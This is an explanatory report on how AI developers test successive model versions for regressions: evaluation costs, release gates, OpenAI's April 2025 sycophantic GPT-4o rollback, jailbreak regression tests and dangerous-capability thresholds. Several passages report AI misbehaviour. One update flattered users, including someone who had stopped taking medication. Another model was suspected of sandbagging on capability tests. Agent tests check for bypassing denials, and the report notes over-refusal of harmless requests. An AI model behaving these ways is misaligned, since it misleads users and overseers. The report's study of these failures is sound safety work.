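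Training data can also resemble the test. Ai2 generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training examples for MATH, and a short training trial on them raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. The score on GSM8K, a separate test, rose by 13.9 points, so the model had learned more than the style of one benchmark. Still, Ai2 keeps question-and-answer data out of pre-training, partly because its large effect on scores could hide the effects of other data.

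A base model must also perform well after post-training. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that a base model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, predicted its scores on other tasks after fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues tested performance after post-training directly by giving checkpoints from their full-length trials a quick round of instruction training and then running the tests for finished models.

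In Hugging Face's experience, developers can safely rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but a change that helps needs a longer trial on a model closer to the final size. The company's trials for SmolLM3 used either a model with 1 billion weights trained on 45 billion tokens or the full-size model trained on 100 billion, less than 1% of the tokens in the final run.

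## What repeated evaluation costs and how it is reduced

A developer who tests every promising checkpoint pays for the tests each time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives an extreme case. The open model family Pythia has 16 models with 154 published checkpoints each, and running a standard set of tests on all 2,464 could cost more than training the models did.

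### The cost of one version

For tests in which a model answers questions, the main cost is

cost = items × answers per item × tokens per answer × price per token × versions tested

Suppose a suite has 20,000 items, the model answers each one four times, each answer takes 5,000 tokens, and a million output tokens cost $20. Each answer then costs $0.10, so evaluating one version costs $8,000 and evaluating 60 versions costs $480,000. The text the model reads and the judge model's tokens add to the total, and their costs are calculated the same way.

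The $20 is the list price that customers pay. A laboratory that runs its own model doesn't pay the provider's profit margin, so its direct cost is probably lower. But the chips it uses for testing can't train models or serve customers at the same time.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of benchmark runs between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. This second estimate rests on only a handful of record-holding models per benchmark. Still, a business that keeps using models of the same quality can expect to pay less for its tests, while a frontier laboratory should expect to pay more to test each new flagship.

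### Agents, long tasks and graders

Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools, cost more to evaluate per item because the model rereads the task's history at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the finished transcript has 20,000 tokens, but the model has read about 200,000 along the way. Providers reduce this cost by charging less for text they have recently processed.

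In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Hugging Face estimates that repeating everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. By October 2026 the leaderboard covered 29,923 attempts, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model and harness were still missing because the tests are expensive.

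*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a run of 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified had a median cost of $163, or $3.26 per task, about as much as 33 of the answers in the example above. The cost of one task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and harness. Developers often save money by not repeating tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of models that operate a computer, ran each model once, following an earlier benchmark on which a run could cost thousands of dollars.

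Long tasks cost the most when the model fails. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each attempt is limited to $300 of computing or 72 hours, and a full run costs roughly $20,000. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and ran out of budget on the other 66. In repeated trials, ten attempts in all, it solved those two every time and never spent more than $271. To check Astra's successor for regressions, a developer could run those two problems for at most $600, and run the other 66 occasionally to test for new abilities.

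Grading can cost more than answering. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, at about $400 per paper. According to Hugging Face, grading one replication costs $66 with a cheap judge model and would cost about $830 with a stronger one. Human graders usually cost even more. If a specialist earns $60 an hour and needs five minutes per answer, each grade costs $5, or 50 times as much as the answer in the example. Grading all 80,000 answers from one version would take about 6,700 hours and cost $400,000.

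### Running the full suite less often

Developers can run a short test first and skip the full suite for versions that fail it. Suppose the developer in the example asks each of the 60 versions 1,000 questions once, for $100 per version, and rejects any that score at least 3 points below the baseline. If 40 versions fail, the short tests cost $6,000 and the 20 full runs cost $160,000, together about a third of the original total.

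If 10% of results change between versions, the standard error is about one point, so the short test would reject a version as good as the baseline about once in 740 tries. A version that is 3 points worse passes half the time, but the full suite is then likely to catch it. The short test will also often miss a loss in one narrow skill, so every release candidate still needs the full suite.

Savings can be much larger for leaderboards. HELM, a large set of tests, cost up to $10,926 per model in 2022. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. Savings that large are unlikely in regression testing, because successive versions of one model usually differ far less than the models on a leaderboard.

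Storing the baseline's answers also saves money. Testing 60 candidates would cost $488,000 if the developer ran the baseline once, and $960,000 if they reran it beside each candidate. A paired comparison still works if the developer keeps the baseline's result for every item. But if the stored run happened to score one point too high, all 60 candidates will look one point worse than they are. A change of servers, which shifted Kaplan's scores, could have the same effect. A developer can guard against this by rerunning the baseline regularly on a sample of items, and on the full suite before a release decision.

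Teams that build agents can replay recorded runs. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that turns a recorded failure into a test. The test runs the team's new code at chosen steps and takes everything else, including the model's replies, from the recording. For six recorded failures, a full replay needed no model calls and gave the same result 20 times out of 20. This method can test changes to the program around the model, but not a new model, because the recorded replies come from the old one.

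### Small subsets of questions

A developer can also shorten the test itself. The method that Hofmann and colleagues used to choose questions adaptively belongs to *item response theory*. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, had used the same theory to pick one small set of questions for every model. They reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 in four steps:

1. They collected the results of about 300 models on every question.
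2. They fitted a formula like Hofmann's, but with several abilities per model, to estimate each question's difficulty and how much it depends on each ability.
3. They sorted the questions into 100 clusters with similar estimates, and kept the question nearest the centre of each.
4. They weighted each of these questions by the size of its cluster, and combined the weighted score with the formula's predictions for the questions they had left out.

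The estimates differed from the full score by about 2 points on average, and by more than 4 for only one of 99 models. But a later paper, *MINCE* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026), reports that the average error of *tinyBenchmarks* on MMLU was 12 times that of its own method. That method uses the results of seven models to work out how many questions a subset needs, then draws that many at random. It asks 1,500 questions from MMLU, 15 times as many as *tinyBenchmarks*, so part of its advantage comes from using more questions.

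Even so, the method can badly misestimate an update's effect. Das and colleagues tested Phi-4-mini, a small model, before and after storing its weights in 4 bits each. On all 541 items of IFEval, a test of following instructions, its score fell 13.3 points, from 75.7% to 62.4%. On their 250-item subset, it fell 23.3 points, from 77.5% to 54.2%. The subset slightly overestimated the original model's score and greatly underestimated the compressed model's, so the two errors added up. In another update, errors like these could hide a loss.

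The table shows what a developer loses by shortening MMLU, assuming that the model answers each question once, each answer costs $0.10, and 10% of results change between versions. The last column is for a hypothetical update that breaks a narrow skill tested by 140 of the questions.

| Questions asked | Cost per version | Smallest reliably detectable drop in the average | Questions testing the broken skill |
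|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 | 8.9 points | about 1 |
| 1,500 | $150 | 2.3 points | about 15 |
| 14,042 | $1,404 | 0.7 points | 140 |

A random set of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing none of the 140 affected ones. Choosing the 100 carefully doesn't solve this, because each chosen question represents a cluster of questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, and an update can break that pattern. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but get complicated ones right.

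Subsets of a benchmark can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) describes subsets that ranked models almost identically to one another but differed consistently from the full benchmark's ranking.

Question statistics also go out of date. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used statistics from 2,998 models released before May 2024 to predict the accuracy of 322 later models. The average error was about 4.5 points, compared with about 3.3 points for models similar to those used to calibrate the test. Both errors are larger than many of the drops a release check has to find.

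Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because they have few tasks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. The rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks, but predictions of scores became unreliable when the harness changed. This filter is a poor choice for regression testing because it removes the tasks that almost every agent passes, and a new failure on one of those is the clearest sign of a regression. Ndzomga also recommends a full run after a large jump in capability.

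### Stopping when the result is clear

A fixed suite spends as much on an obviously bad version as on a borderline one. With a *sequential test*, the developer checks the evidence as results arrive. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a version whose changed answers are half losses and half gains from one where 60% are losses:

1. The items run in random order, and the evidence starts at 1.
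2. Each loss multiplies the evidence by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and each gain multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Unchanged items don't affect it.
3. If the evidence reaches 16, the developer stops and reports a regression. If it falls to 0.21, the developer stops and concludes that there isn't one.

These limits give roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real regression. If the first 30 changes are 24 losses and 6 gains, the evidence is 20.8, so the developer can stop after about 300 items instead of 1,000. With the 60 losses and 40 gains of the earlier example, the evidence ends at only 7.5, and the developer needs more items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also makes the point that close comparisons may need almost the whole benchmark.

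The limits have to allow for repeated checking. If a developer instead applies an ordinary 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is about 19%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling only where results are still uncertain. In an example with 200 items and ten attempts at each, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts and reached conclusions equivalent to the full run's. Much of that saving probably came from cutting repeated attempts at the same item, so a suite with one attempt per question would save less. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports a 78% saving from a sequential test of agents that stopped after 22 attempts on average, but its experiments with deliberately induced regressions were still in preparation.

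Stopping early can hide a narrow regression, because the average may look fine after 300 items even though the remaining 700 include the only questions on some subject. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) also warns that the stopping point can vary from run to run, which makes results harder to reproduce. A sensible compromise is to stop early only to reject a version, and to finish the suite before accepting one.

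### Cheap graders backed by expensive ones

A cheap judge can grade every answer and pass the doubtful ones to a stronger judge or a person. If the cheap judge costs a twentieth as much per answer as the stronger one and passes 15% of answers to it, grading costs 5% + 15% = 20% of what it would cost to use the stronger judge for every answer.

Mathematical proofs are a hard test for cheap judges. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) compared three cheap judges with frontier models on 200 proofs that people had graded. Two of the three agreed with the human grades about as well as the frontier models did, at 4 to 100 times lower cost, though a sample of 200 can't rule out a difference of a few points. Grayzel then combined the three judges on 1,000 proofs. When all three had to agree before a proof passed, 85.5% of the passed proofs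 were correct, the highest share for any rule. A majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs (91.2%). For regression testing, the stricter rule is usually better because a wrong pass can hide a regression.

It is hard to know which answers to pass on to a more expensive grader. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a judge that abstains when it is unsure, with a threshold meant to keep its error rate below 10%. When the threshold was set on an easier benchmark than the one under test, the error rate reached 20%. A new version could cause the same problem if its answers are harder to grade than the baseline's. Abstentions also cost money because the more expensive grader has to decide those comparisons. On one benchmark, a judge decided only about a quarter of the comparisons itself.

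In a regression test, the developer can send the stronger judge every item whose grade changed, since those items determine the difference in scores. But this misses wrong answers that the cheap judge accepts from the new version, so the developer also needs to send the stronger judge a random sample of each version's apparently unchanged items.

### Elapsed time and expert labour

Parallel testing saves time but not computation. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut an evaluation from weeks to hours. Running tests in parallel can't shorten a single long task, because each step depends on the one before. An attempt at one of Epoch AI's problems can take three days however many machines are available.

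Kapoor and colleagues built a shared harness that cut the work of setting up a benchmark from as much as a week of one person's time to hours. They discovered a serious fault in one agent's harness only after paying for the runs, and had to leave out its results. Quick checks of the harness and a few transcripts before a full run could avoid some of this waste.

For the largest laboratories, time and skilled people may be scarcer than money. Hugging Face compares evaluation bills of tens of thousands of dollars with training costs of $50 million to $100 million for a frontier model. If a suite takes three days and experts need two more to read the failures, a team that handles one candidate at a time can release at most once a working week, and each failed candidate delays the release by another week. Slow testing also encourages teams to put more changes into each version, which makes it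 harder to find the change that caused a regression.

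## How test results decide whether an update ships

After testing, developers use gates, or release criteria, to decide whether the candidate replaces the version in use. Two developers with the same test results can reach opposite decisions because their gates differ.

### Four kinds of gate

Suppose a chatbot's release candidate is better at coding than its baseline, slightly worse at refusing harmful requests and much slower. The refusal test uses 2,000 harmful requests, with 200 in each of ten categories, including self-harm.

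| Measurement | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved | 70% | 78% |
| Harmful requests refused, all categories | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Harmful requests refused, self-harm only | 97% | 88% |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrive | 8 seconds | 14 seconds |

An *absolute minimum* is a level that every version must reach. If the developer requires 65% on coding, 95% on refusals and a time under 15 seconds, the candidate passes, although users will wait 75% longer. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for a marketing assistant. The gate rejected two versions in 38 test runs, and would have passed both if it had not measured how often answers cited their sources. A minimum set well below the usual score can miss a large decline. The assistant normally completed 92 to 95% of its tasks and the minimum was 80%, so an update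 could have lost 12 points and still passed.

A *maximum loss* limits the decline from the baseline. Suppose the coding score and the overall refusal score may each fall by at most 2 points, and waiting times may rise by at most a quarter. The candidate's overall refusal score fell by only 1.5 points, so it fails only because it is too slow. If the engineers made it faster, they could release it without fixing the self-harm problem. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a training pipeline that applies a 5-point limit separately to the test set of every earlier release, which helps protect skills that older versions had.

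If a developer compares each version only with the one before, small losses can add up without blocking a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the safety scores for sexual content involving minors as 0.924 for GPT-5.1 Instant and 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810 for the next three versions. A limit of 0.07 on the drop per update would have allowed all three updates, although the total drop was 0.114.

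Whether an update ships also depends on how the gate treats uncertainty. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a candidate that lost 2.2 points in one of 32 categories when the limit was 2. With 512 items per category, a gate that blocked only statistically significant excess losses released the candidate in 99.7% of trials. A non-inferiority gate, which requires the data to rule out an excessive loss, released it in 2.6%. A loss 0.2 points over the limit matters little in practice, but the significance-based gate can also miss larger losses when data are scarce. If the true loss is 20 points, the limit 5 and the standard error 10, it still releases the candidate 56% of the time. However, when Zhang and colleagues tried the non-inferiority gate on real models, small classifiers of handwritten digits, it kept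 the old version every time because they had too little data to approve a new one.

A *veto* blocks the release if any single category fails. For example, if the score for each category of harmful request may fall by at most 3 points, a candidate that falls further on self-harm is blocked, whatever it gains in coding or speed. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto for systems that answer questions from a company's own documents. Any failure on its fixed list, which includes leaks of personal data, blocks the release even if somebody has mistakenly set that test to be ignored.

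With *human judgment*, reviewers weigh all the results together. They would read the self-harm answers and probably block the candidate if it had described methods of self-harm. If the judge model had misread supportive answers as harmful, they might approve it. They could also release it only in a coding tool, where people already wait minutes for a result, and keep the old version for chat. Other reviewers could reach a different decision from the same table.

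### Blocking and tracking tests

Only *blocking* tests count toward the release gate. The results of *tracking* tests go into the report but cannot stop a release by themselves. Zeloni and colleagues let each project set a measure to "observe", "review" or "block".

A new test often starts as a tracking test because nobody yet knows how noisy it is or whether its grader is reliable. Zeloni and colleagues ask for at least 100 cases labelled by people before a judge model's scores can block a release. They compared how well two judge models detected answers that the source documents didn't support. The cheaper one, GPT-4.1 nano, returned perfectly formatted scores, but its AUROC was only 0.603, compared with 0.783 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for guessing.

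Developers also need a rule for tests that did not run. The pipeline in *The Frontier Must Grow* counts an unmeasured check as a failure, while Zeloni and colleagues send the case to a person. Either rule prevents a crashed test from being counted as a pass, but neither helps with a quality that has no test.

In early 2025, OpenAI's tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination (invented facts) and deception mainly to track progress.

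### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of the decision.

OpenAI makes such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The changes in this update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

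*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes how OpenAI chose among candidate versions of an update. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran *A/B tests*, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

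Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disagreed. One member told the newspaper that HH had felt off, and the team found it too eager to prolong conversations and to praise people. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told the newspaper that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific warning and overruled it.

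None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had instructed the model to avoid it in its published guidelines and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Offline scores and A/B results were good, so OpenAI decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

Users complained at once. ChatGPT told one person who jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists a more serious report, in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

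OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged when he criticised "the last couple of" updates. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG would have been a poor baseline for a maximum-loss gate, which would have measured only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG.

### What failed

OpenAI had no sycophancy score, so a stricter numerical threshold for release would not have stopped the update. The A/B test could not make up for the missing score. It is valuable evidence because real users make requests that no fixed test suite contains, but ratings and return visits measure what people enjoy, and flattery can raise both. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on user ratings, so good ratings afterwards were weak independent evidence of quality. In its first statement on the rollback,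 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's expert testers noticed something odd, but their doubts could not block a launch when the metrics were positive. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks launching despite such doubts is a natural mistake for engineers, whose main skill is improving measurable scores. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, enough to make the evaluation seem complete. He adds that new models often behave oddly, and testers can find it hard to tell what is wrong or whether they are imagining it.

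OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is people's impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release, and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. Georgetown Law noted three months later that nobody outside the company had been able to verify the changes, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the scores it requires for release.

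### Numbers or judgment

One argument for strict numerical gates is that the same results always lead to the same decision, whoever is on duty. A developer can also check afterwards why a version passed. Gates are also fast. Maiorano's gate runs after every change that engineers merge into the main copy of the code, which would be impractical if a committee had to meet each time.

Gates also offer some protection from commercial pressure. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such a target gives managers a reason to excuse a drop in safety in a popular candidate. A limit they set earlier is harder to argue away, provided they cannot quietly change it.

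The best argument for human judgment is that some qualities have no adequate test. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that problems with conversational tone and flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". People can also notice when a team has tuned a model to pass its release tests, for instance by making it refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. A team can also keep producing candidates until one passes by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that all slightly exceeded the permitted loss and tested them on the same data without correcting for the number of attempts. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials.

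A developer can hold back any candidate that fails a blocking test or draws a serious objection from reviewers, even if it does well on the other measure. This rule would have stopped the GPT-4o update, but it would also stop some good updates, since testers often find something odd in a new model. A developer can limit the delays by asking testers to write down their concerns before they see the A/B results, and then turning each concern into a quick test. For example, engineers could have given HH and the version it would replace a few hundred bad business plans and counted how many each one praised.

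### Releases in 2026

OpenAI can now stop a release because of how the model behaves. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). The company has been more lenient with ordinary ChatGPT updates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) reports that the new version did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of content. The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 0.926 to 0.866 for sexual content and from 0.923 to 0.895 for self-harm. OpenAI released the new version anyway. It relied on filters in ChatGPT to reduce the sexual content, and its online trials had shown no increase in bad answers about self-harm.

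GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, fell from 0.867 to 0.703 on gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 on sexual content. Both drops were statistically significant. OpenAI again used a filter for sexual content, but the extra protection it described for gore covered only users it believed might be under 18. It called the new version "comparable" to the old one in the other categories, meaning that the differences were not statistically significant. But the score for hateful content fell from 0.904 to 0.827, and that test probably had too few items to show whether the model had become worse. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, treating such results as reassuring let harmful candidates through.

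In both March and May, OpenAI cited online trials of this kind and promised to investigate why the online and offline results differed. Until it has an explanation, the trials are a weak reason to discount a drop in the offline scores. Only a small share of conversations concern self-harm, so a trial with few users may include too few of these conversations to reveal a change.

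## Repeating safety evaluations for successive versions

The scores that fell for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant measured how well each model followed OpenAI's policy on harmful requests. Developers must also test whether new versions of their most capable models can do something dangerous that no earlier version could. They check safeguards by looking for a drop from the previous version's score, and dangerous capabilities by looking for a score above a fixed threshold.

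### Checking that safeguards still hold

Many safeguard tests replay old attacks. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model break its own rules, for example by presenting a request for an attack tool as a scene in a novel. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, so OpenAI also ran fresh rounds with its latest automated attackers.

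According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), when the company identifies a failure in how its agents behave, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around it and tracks the results from one model generation to the next. Some of these tasks check whether an agent bypasses an explicit denial, hides an obstacle from the user or carries out unauthorized requests from other agents. OpenAI also runs many tests on smaller updates. Its safety report on the October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers prohibited content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in text that the model reads, health answers, invented facts and deception.

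Safeguards can weaken while a model improves in other ways. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of the two models the company released on 17 November 2026. After "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which thezvi thinks made up for part of the loss. After such a change, a developer also needs to repeat its tests on harmless requests to check that the model still answers them.

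### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to thousands of people being killed or gravely injured, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk and needs safeguards even during development.

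| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
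| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI's biology threshold measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and its self-improvement threshold measures it against researchers' productivity in 2024. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous one instead of using these fixed baselines, many small gains could add up to a large one without any single update seeming to add much.

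OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets scores in advance that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to its release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can request a *deep dive*. This may involve laboratory studies, attempts by human experts to provoke harmful behaviour, or assessments by outside organisations. The committee then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

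### Drawing out the model's best performance

Most regression suites test a model roughly as its users will receive it. A test of dangerous capabilities has to measure the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, and reaching that level is called *elicitation*. OpenAI uses the model's most capable settings, the best available harness and a version that almost never refuses, which may have to be made separately. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same.

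Refusals can hide an increase in ability. Suppose a test has 100 questions about dangerous laboratory work. The old version refuses 10 and gets 60 of the other 90 right, so it scores 60%. The new version refuses 40 and gets 48 of the other 60 right, so it scores 48%. The score has fallen by 12 points, but the share of attempted questions answered correctly has risen from 67% to 80%. Anyone who gets past the refusals may have a more dangerous tool than before.

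As in a non-inferiority test, the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 65% and the model scores 58% on 100 questions. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is 58 + 1.645 × 4.9, or 66.1%, so the data don't rule out a model at the threshold. With 400 questions the limit would be 62.1%. A poor harness lowers the score on every question, so adding questions can't correct for it. OpenAI therefore treats any single elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and reassesses its tests as techniques improve.

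Safety evaluations of a new version take weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Developers can follow the code, which dates from July 2025, to show that they comply with EU law. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release and spent three of those weeks on active testing.

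Careful evaluators can disagree about how a new version compares with the last. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability and slightly better on those for Critical capability. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, which is known as *sandbagging*, but differences between the tests could also explain the results. The disagreement did not affect the High classification, because OpenAI already treated the model as having reached that threshold, but it would matter a great deal for a model just below a threshold. OpenAI's framework accounts for sandbagging by using either an elicitation method that overcomes it or a deliberately high estimate of the model's ability.

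### What triggers a new assessment

A full assessment of every small update would take too long, so developers need rules for when to carry one out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks the existing safeguards report does not address. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
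- an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how an existing model is offered, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights
- an update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability

The condition for updates is partly circular, since a developer can't discover an unexpected increase without testing for one. Developers therefore have to run the quick automated tests on every update to find out when the more demanding ones are needed. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

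Under a footnote, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model that has not reached the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, because a smaller or compressed copy is usually no more capable than the original. The same reasoning does not apply to safeguards, which even Kaplan's harmless medical training weakened.

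OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report if post-training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk.

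A six-month limit is useful because a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights, for example if someone builds a better harness for it or attackers learn how to use it. A rule that requires re-evaluation only after updates would miss these cases.

Neither kind of trigger determines what a developer should do once a model crosses the highest threshold. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August 2026 the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework.

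### When an older result can stand for a newer version

A developer saves the most work when one full assessment also covers later versions. This is easiest to justify when the tested version scored well below the threshold. Suppose it scored 50 on a test with a threshold of 65, updates have added at most 4 points each, and better elicitation might add another 5. The score could be as high as 63 after two updates and 67 after three, so the old result can cover two updates, but the third needs a full assessment. This assumes that updates stay about as small as before, which the automated tests have to confirm each time.

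The developer can also assume that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI says it has done so when it could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold, even without direct evidence. In December 2025, the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). The developer then no longer has to prove that a model is harmless, but the safeguards have to work on every version.

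Developers also rely on similarities between models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) covered a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, though the company still tested Terra separately for jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse earlier ones.

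Models with similar general ability can still fall on different sides of a safety threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to thezvi, the two scored very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, yet OpenAI judged that Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement and Sol did not. A developer who had tested only Sol and relied on the general index would have wrongly cleared Astra. Comparisons between models therefore need tests closely tied to the dangerous capability. For self-improvement, OpenAI's tests include finding the cause of failed research experiments and reducing the time needed to train a small language model.

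Outside evaluators often have to test an earlier checkpoint than the one released, because their work takes weeks and the developer keeps training the model. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, miclchen quotes Google as saying that external groups tested a February 2024 checkpoint for a number of weeks. Their findings on dangerous capabilities are more likely to hold for a later version than their findings on safeguards, since a little more post-training can change what a model refuses. The developer can check by running the same automated tests on the earlier checkpoint and the release candidate. If the results agree within a small margin, the outside evaluation probably still applies; otherwise, the evaluators need access to the newer version.

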